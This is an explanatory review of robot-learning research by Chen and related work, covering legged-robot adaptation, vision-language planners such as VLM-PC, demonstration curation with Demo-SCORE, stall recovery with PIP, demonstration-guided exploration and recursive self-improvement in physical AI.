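One approach does without a value function. In *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapt models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. They argue that a single episode has too little data to learn a good value function, so their method, TT-VLA, uses a separate pretrained model to estimate how much of the task is complete and rewards each action for the progress it makes. The gains in simulation were small. When objects or the robot started in new positions, or an object moved partway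 through, one model's average success rate rose from 36.4% to 39.8%.

Another approach is to give the policy a longer memory. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robot bodies. The policy adapts using its recent experience, without changing its weights. When the researchers locked a robot dog's knee mid-walk, the robot was walking on its other three legs within two or three seconds.

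However, they say that adapting within one attempt "may be impossible" in very unstable cases. A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first trial but walked steadily on its third, because the policy could use its memory of the earlier falls. If a robot can survive a fall, allowing it a few attempts may be more sensible than requiring it to succeed on the first.

*Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) is closer to ROAM. A simulated six-legged robot loses the use of a leg and tries up to ten gaits from a library of 24, without a reset between them. A gait that works for a moment may fail later, so Kim uses simulations of longer walks to predict which gaits will last. This reduced the rate of very poor final gaits by 27.8 percentage points compared with a more standard search. Walking quality was still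 low after the robot lost all or part of a leg, which fits the warning that a repertoire may not contain a good option.

Robots can also adapt to sudden changes in their own bodies. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a robot dog kept walking after researchers restricted the joints of one front leg, which it then used like a crutch. It occasionally failed under extreme conditions.

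*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) used about 30 minutes of real-world data per task to adapt a walking policy that had failed every trial. The adapted policy succeeded in four of five trials with a 15 kg load and all five on oily ground. Half an hour is fast for robot training, but a robot on a rescue mission may not have that long to practice.

### VLM-PC

ROAM chooses a behavior for the current moment but does not plan a route. That isn't enough for a robot that crawls under a couch and finds a dead end, because it has to remember what it tried, back out and go around.

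Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2024), in *Commonsense Reasoning for Legged Robot Adaptation with Vision-Language Models*, used GPT-4o for these decisions. GPT-4o is a vision-language model, which means that it can take both images and text as input and reply in text. Their system, VLM-Predictive Control (VLM-PC), was first posted in 2024 and published in 2025. The Go1 has six skills: walking forward or backward, turning left or right, crawling, and climbing. VLM-PC repeats four steps:

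1. GPT-4o receives the current camera image along with all the earlier images, prompts and replies.
2. It assesses what progress the robot has made and whether the last skill worked.
3. It plans several skills ahead, compares this plan with the previous one, and keeps the better of the two.
4. The robot carries out only the first skill in the plan, for a short, medium or long time.

Model predictive control, an established engineering method, involves planning several moves but making only one before planning again. It suits this problem because GPT-4o has general information about crawling but not about how well this particular robot crawls. If the first skill fails, the next plan can take that into account.

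The researchers built two indoor and three outdoor courses, each with a red chew toy as the goal. The robot had no map and had to reach the toy within 100 seconds of movement. Each version of the system had five trials per course:

| Version | Successes out of 25 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full VLM-PC | 16 | 64% |
| Without multi-step planning | 9 | 36% |
| Without history | 5 | 20% |
| Random skills | 3 | 12% |

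Planning ahead improved the success rate on three courses and made no difference on the other two. Without history, the robot never succeeded on the course with the dead end under the couch. On the third outdoor course, which required climbing a curb and a plank, all three versions that used GPT-4o succeeded 60% of the time.

On two courses, the researchers also gave GPT-4o photos of the site labeled with the best skill to use. Success rose from 80% to 100% on one and from 60% to 100% on the other. But someone has to visit the site first and work out what the robot should do, which makes the method much less useful for sending robots to unfamiliar places.

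The robot's head-mounted camera was another weakness, because the view could look clear while the body was still stuck on an obstacle. Chen and colleagues suggest adding more sensors or reconstructing the scene in three dimensions.

### Later vision-language planners

More recent systems still use vision-language models to interpret a scene, but give them less direct control over the robot. *SkillHarness* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets a model propose skills, then checks each proposal before the robot acts on it. The checks cover the shape of the obstacle, whether the proposal is out of date, and whether switching skills is safe. For example, the robot cannot abandon a jump halfway across a gap, even if the model proposes it.

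On simulated routes with five obstacles, the system succeeded in 45 of 50 trials with the checks and 12 of 50 without them. The researchers used the five failures to improve the rules, then tested a real robot on routes with two to five types of terrain. It completed all 40 trials with the checks and 6 of 40 without them.

The model chose the right skill for 91 of 100 photos, so recognizing obstacles was not the main difficulty. At that rate, about 62% of the simulated routes, each with five obstacles, would have succeeded without the checks if nothing else had gone wrong, but only 24% did. Much of the problem was probably timing. For instance, a staircase visible behind a platform could prompt the model to stop climbing before the robot was over the platform.

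Miki, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild*, have the model label what is in view and rate how risky each thing is to walk on, instead of choosing skills. A gravel path might be low risk and a lake high risk. Other software turns the ratings into a map, and two policies trained by reinforcement learning handle the route and the footsteps. The robot can keep reacting to the ground between the model's answers. The system is also called ROAM, but it is unrelated to Chen's.

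Miki and colleagues argue that vision-language models are still poor at precise spatial reasoning. They compared ways of planning paths in 27 photographed scenes. With the risk ratings and a standard route planner, 99% of the path was on safe ground. When the model drew the path itself by listing image coordinates, only 67% to 71% was safe, compared with 90% for a straight line to the goal. VLM-PC prompts its model for a skill rather than a path, so these results are only indirect evidence about VLM-PC's weaknesses.

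Their robot also completed a 10.1 km hike in the Swiss Alps and was autonomous 96.7% of the time. People had to intervene at two construction zones, once after the robot walked into a fence, so the hike would count as a failure under the rules of single-life deployment.

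## Teaching robots from video, demonstrations and their own attempts

A robot can adapt during an attempt only if it has already learned some useful skills. Demonstrations are the most direct source of these skills, but a person has to spend time recording them for every new task. In Chen's early robotics papers, she and Suraj Nair tried to reduce this work by using photos, videos of people and captions. Her 2025 papers combine demonstrations with the results of the robot's own attempts at the task.

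### Photos, videos and captions

A robot that explores at random spends much of its time moving its arm through empty space. *Batch Exploration with Examples for Scalable Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Nam and colleagues, 2020) introduced BEE, a method that directs the robot toward relevant objects using up to 100 images of useful situations, such as the gripper at a drawer handle. Several classifiers learn to distinguish these images from the robot's own experience, and the robot plans movements toward states that at least one classifier rates as similar to the images. On a real desk, the robot interacted with the target drawer about ten times as often as one that explored wherever its predictions were uncertain. The benefit for later tasks was smaller. In simulation, a robot planning with BEE's data opened a drawer 42% of the time, compared with 36% for the next-best method, but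 random exploration gave equally good data for pushing a door surrounded by five distracting objects.

A robot also needs a way to judge whether it is succeeding. In *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, Chen, Nair and Finn (2021) trained a classifier called DVD to decide whether two videos show the same task, even if one shows a person and the other a robot. Given a video of a person doing a task, the robot chooses the movements whose predicted camera footage best matches that video. They tested four versions of DVD, which used different amounts of human video, on a real robot in a toy kitchen that was absent from its training data. The best results were 13 successes in 20 trials for closing a door and 14 in 20 for pushing a tissue box in a new direction. For each task, the other versions succeeded 7 to 11 times. With a classifier trained only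 on robot videos, the robot closed the door at most 5 times and pushed the box correctly at most 8 times.

*Language-Driven Representation Learning for Robotics* (Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues, 2023) introduces Voltron, which uses language to improve how a robot interprets images. Voltron learns by filling in hidden parts of video frames, with a caption as a hint. One version sometimes had to write the caption as well. On a test of finding an object from a description, such as a pen to the front left of an orange can, Voltron's average precision was 89%, compared with 63% for the better of two earlier methods retrained on the same videos. Writing captions helped the network recognize what a person was trying to do but made it worse at some control tasks.

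### When a successful demonstration does harm

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in a set of demonstrations. Developers can easily discard failed demonstrations, but Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, found that some successful ones are worth discarding too. For example, a person may pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl and still get it into a rack, but the spoon is more likely to slip when a robot copies this grip. In other successful demonstrations, the robot's arms may block its camera's view at the critical moment, or the strategy may be too rare in the set for the policy to learn it well.

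A policy that imitates all the demonstrations copies their mix of strategies. Suppose half the demonstrations use a grip that works for the robot 95% of the time, and half use one that works 50% of the time. The policy will succeed about 72.5% of the time, even though every demonstration succeeded. Removing the demonstrations that use the second grip could raise this to 95%, if enough demonstrations remain.

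People may find it hard to tell which strategies will be unreliable for a robot. The paper's method, Demo-SCORE, uses the robot's own attempts to find out:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations, saving several versions of it along the way.
2. Let each version attempt the task, and record which attempts succeed.
3. For each version except the last, train a small classifier to predict from the robot's joint positions whether an attempt will succeed. Keep the classifier that does best on the last version's attempts.
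4. Apply this classifier to the demonstrations, discard those that resemble failed attempts, and train the policy again on the rest.

A demonstration with states s₁ to s_T stays in the dataset if

(1/T) Σ q(sₜ) > γ,

where q(sₜ) is the classifier's estimate of the chance of success from state sₜ, and γ is its average estimate over the attempts in its own training data. Testing each classifier on a different version of the policy matters because a classifier can latch onto quirks of one version. When the researchers left this check out, average success on one task fell from 94.4% to 88.5%.

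Just Train Twice also learned from a first model's errors, but it repeated the difficult examples instead of removing them. The difference makes sense because a classifier has to recognize waterbirds on land, whereas a robot that can pick up a spoon by the handle doesn't need a second, less reliable grip.

The researchers tested Demo-SCORE on two simulated tasks, inserting a peg into a socket with two arms and placing a square nut on a peg. They mixed demonstrations from programs that used different strategies and, for the nut, from a skilled person. Average success rates across the mixtures were:

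| Training method | Peg insertion | Square nut |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 58.3% | 79.9% |
| More weight on demonstrations the policy fits easily | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| All data, labeled as success or failure | 61.3% | 87.1% |
| All demonstrations plus successful attempts | 79.9% | 88.2% |
| Demo-SCORE | 90.8% | 94.4% |

The last three methods had the same 400 attempts to learn from. Each policy's score is the best it reached at any point in training, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. With only 80 attempts, Demo-SCORE still averaged 92.0% on the nut task, compared with 81.6% for adding successful attempts.

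The method discarded 35 demonstrations from a mixture of 200 by a skilled person and 20 by a program, so at least 15 of those discarded were the person's. The final policy succeeded 96.1% of the time.

On a real two-armed robot, four of the tasks were putting a spoon in a rack, moving a chocolate bar between plates, picking up a marker, and picking up a strawberry. Demo-SCORE raised success rates on these by 15 to 40 percentage points, almost 30 on average. For the strawberry, it tended to discard demonstrations in which the robot approached from above instead of from the side. A fifth task, filling a cup with jellybeans and delivering it, used 124 crowdsourced demonstrations and 100 from experts, and complete successes rose from 0% to 20%.

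These are large gains, but the real-robot tests compared Demo-SCORE only with training on all the demonstrations. Adding the robot's successful attempts to the training data, the next-best method in simulation, might have provided much of the benefit. The researchers also deliberately collected a mix of strategies for the four shorter tasks, so the gains would probably be smaller with a more uniform dataset.

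Chen and colleagues point out that the first policy must succeed at least sometimes, although partial credit for stages of the task can help, as it did with the jellybeans. The policy must also be able to reproduce the strategies in the demonstrations, since its attempts provide little evidence about strategies it doesn't use. Finally, discarding demonstrations narrows the range of situations in the training data. They therefore recommend the method for the last stage of training on a particular task, and advise against using it earlier, when broad data may help. Discarding demonstrations could make a policy more reliable in familiar situations but less able to cope with distribution shift.

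In the paper's acknowledgments, Chen credits her OpenAI superalignment grant, although Demo-SCORE may not be the project she proposed for it.

### Getting a stalled robot moving

In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) call it idling when a robot fails because it almost stops moving. For example, a robot may reach for a glass, stop just before grasping it, and stay there until time runs out.

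People often pause before a difficult movement, and a policy trained on their demonstrations can learn to pause too. A person soon moves on, but a robot's camera image hardly changes while it is still, so the policy tends to choose the same tiny movement again. The researchers found that the policy's candidate actions varied about six times less when the robot was idle than when it was moving. Idling can also occur without pauses in the training data. When a real robot used a policy trained on simulation data that contained no pauses, 90% of its failures included idling, which the researchers attribute partly to differences between the simulation and the real world.

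One remedy is to delete small movements from the demonstrations and have the policy carry out longer sequences before it checks the cameras again. In simulation, this cut the share of failures that included idling from 84.9% to 3.5%. But it often lowered the overall success rate, perhaps because precise work requires small movements.

The researchers' alternative, Pause-Induced Perturbations (PIP), leaves the demonstrations alone and acts when the robot stalls. It treats the robot as idle if its joint positions s change by less than a small threshold ε for more than T steps in a row:

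‖sₜ₊₁ − sₜ‖ < ε.

It then moves the arms part of the way back toward their starting position s₀, with the command

a = σsₜ + (1 − σ)s₀.

With σ = 0.6, a joint that started at 0° and is now at 50° receives a target of 30°. The policy then tries again from a slightly different position. Like the single-life method QWALE, PIP steers the robot back toward familiar states, but it needs no value function or extra training.

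On nine simulated two-arm tasks, with 1,000 trials each, PIP raised the success rate by an average of 4.4 percentage points. The gain was almost 10 points for putting fruit in a bowl and averaged 7 for putting objects on racks. It was smaller for insertion tasks, where objects often ended up in positions too different from the training data for a small movement to help. PIP also did better than adding random noise to the robot's actions or favoring actions it had not tried.

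In the real-world test, a robot arm with a three-fingered hand had to pick up a connector and plug it into a socket. When the arm stalled, PIP raised it by 5 cm. The success rate for the whole task rose by 15 percentage points with one connector and 35 with the other. Each method had only 20 trials, so the 15-point gain represents three more successes.

Chen and colleagues say that idling causes these failures, but their results suggest that it is often a symptom of another problem. Deleting small movements nearly eliminated idling without making the policy more successful, and PIP rescued only a minority of the simulated attempts that would have failed. A robot may stop because it is already in a situation it can't handle, in which case getting it moving again won't necessarily help.

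Stalls are still useful as a guide to what the robot should learn. The researchers retrained the policy on its attempts with PIP, by maximizing

α E_success[log π(a|s)] − (1 − α) E_idle[log π(a|s)] − β KL(π₀, π).

The first term makes actions from successful attempts more likely. The second makes actions that led to idling in failed attempts less likely, and the third keeps the new policy π close to the original π₀. After training on 5,000 attempts per task, ordinary methods gained almost nothing from another 250, while PIP's policy continued to improve. In a separate test with two rounds of 1,000 attempts per task, penalizing the actions that led to idling added about 3 points.

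The researchers expect little benefit for policies that rarely fail by idling, such as those trained on plenty of data. They also suggest using stalls to decide which new demonstrations to collect, or when a person should step in.

### Demonstrations as hints about what to try

A policy trained only by imitation is unlikely to outperform its demonstrators. Reinforcement learning can do better, but a robot rewarded only for finishing a task may almost never finish it by chance. Many methods therefore add a penalty for departing from the demonstrations. This speeds up early learning, but later it can stop the policy from finding a better way to do the task.

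Dong, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Imitation Guidance*, a paper on which Chen was an equal first author, use demonstrations only to choose what the robot explores. Their method, Data-Guided Noise (DGN), draws each training action from a bell-shaped distribution

a ~ N(μ(s), Σ(s)).

Reinforcement learning sets the center μ(s), the policy's own choice in state s. A second network learns the spread Σ(s) from the demonstrations, as the value that makes the demonstrators' actions most probable given the policy's current choices.

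With one dimension and one demonstrated action, the best-fitting standard deviation is the distance between that action and the policy's choice. If the demonstrator moved the gripper 3 cm farther left than the policy would, the robot tries a wide range of movements to the left and right but keeps its movements in other directions close to the policy's choice. Because the distribution is symmetrical, the robot tries the right as often as the left, and it learns from the reward which is better. A version that also shifted the center of the distribution toward the demonstrations performed about the same.

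As the policy improves, this noise could pull it away from what it has learned. DGN therefore reduces the noise over time, or turns it off once the policy succeeds in half of its last ten training episodes.

The researchers tested DGN on seven simulated tasks. In three, a robot hand had to spin a pen, open a door or move a ball, and in the other four, an arm had to lift a cube, sort a can, place a square nut or hang up a tool. They compared DGN with RLPD, which mixes demonstrations into the data for reinforcement learning, and with two methods that keep the policy close to the demonstrations. DGN matched or beat all three methods on every task. It did about twice as well as RLPD at moving the ball, the hardest of the hand tasks. The paper reports learning curves from three runs per method but no table of final success rates, so small differences are hard to judge.

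A fourth method, IBRL, trains a separate imitation policy and chooses between its suggestions and those of the reinforcement learning policy. On the two tasks where the researchers compared IBRL with DGN, it did about as well when its imitation policy was good, but much worse when they trained that policy for only 100 steps, which is a severe handicap. DGN also did better in a more realistic test that used successful demonstrations from inexperienced operators with varied strategies.

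The spread has to depend on the state. When the spread was the same in every state, DGN did worse than RLPD on the can and tool tasks. Dong and colleagues tested only this bell-shaped form of guidance and say that others might work better. Their simulated robots received the exact positions of the objects, which a real robot would have to estimate from its cameras.

### Robots that improve themselves in 2026

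Demo-SCORE and PIP use a robot's experience to improve its policy, but people designed the procedure for doing so. Some newer systems let AI change that procedure. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes ENPIRE, in which coding agents use the results of robot experiments to modify the training software. RECAP, another 2026 system, is closer to Chen's work because it updates a policy using experience from deployment and corrections from people.

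Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, propose a four-level scale for such claims:

| Level | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The robot adapts during an attempt but keeps nothing afterward |
| L1 | Experience improves its later, independent attempts |
| L2 | The system changes its own learning process and uses the new version |
| L3 | The new process produces better learning than the old one in a controlled comparison |

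On this scale, using PIP to move a stalled arm is L0, as is choosing behaviors during an attempt with ROAM or VLM-PC. Retraining on PIP's attempts is L1, and so is Demo-SCORE. Demo-SCORE learns which data to keep, but always by the same procedure.

Luo and colleagues report that studies of physical robots have not yet isolated any gains from recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement to the learning process helps produce the next. They also warn that collecting more data autonomously often brings modest gains that level off or reverse. Chen's results with PIP fit this pattern, since ordinary retraining had stopped helping while attempts focused on the difficult moments still helped. Demo-SCORE uses the robot's attempts differently, as evidence about which existing data to trust.

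Both methods depend on knowing which attempts succeeded. Luo and colleagues note that an automatic check can miss failures its sensors don't detect, and that further training can then reinforce the mistake. For example, if a check counted a badly held spoon as a success, Demo-SCORE could keep demonstrations it should discard. Real attempts also take time and wear out hardware, so it is useful that Demo-SCORE can learn from 80 simulated attempts.

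Chen did all the research described here as a student. The selected papers on her homepage end in 2025 and include none from her time as a research scientist at Google DeepMind.
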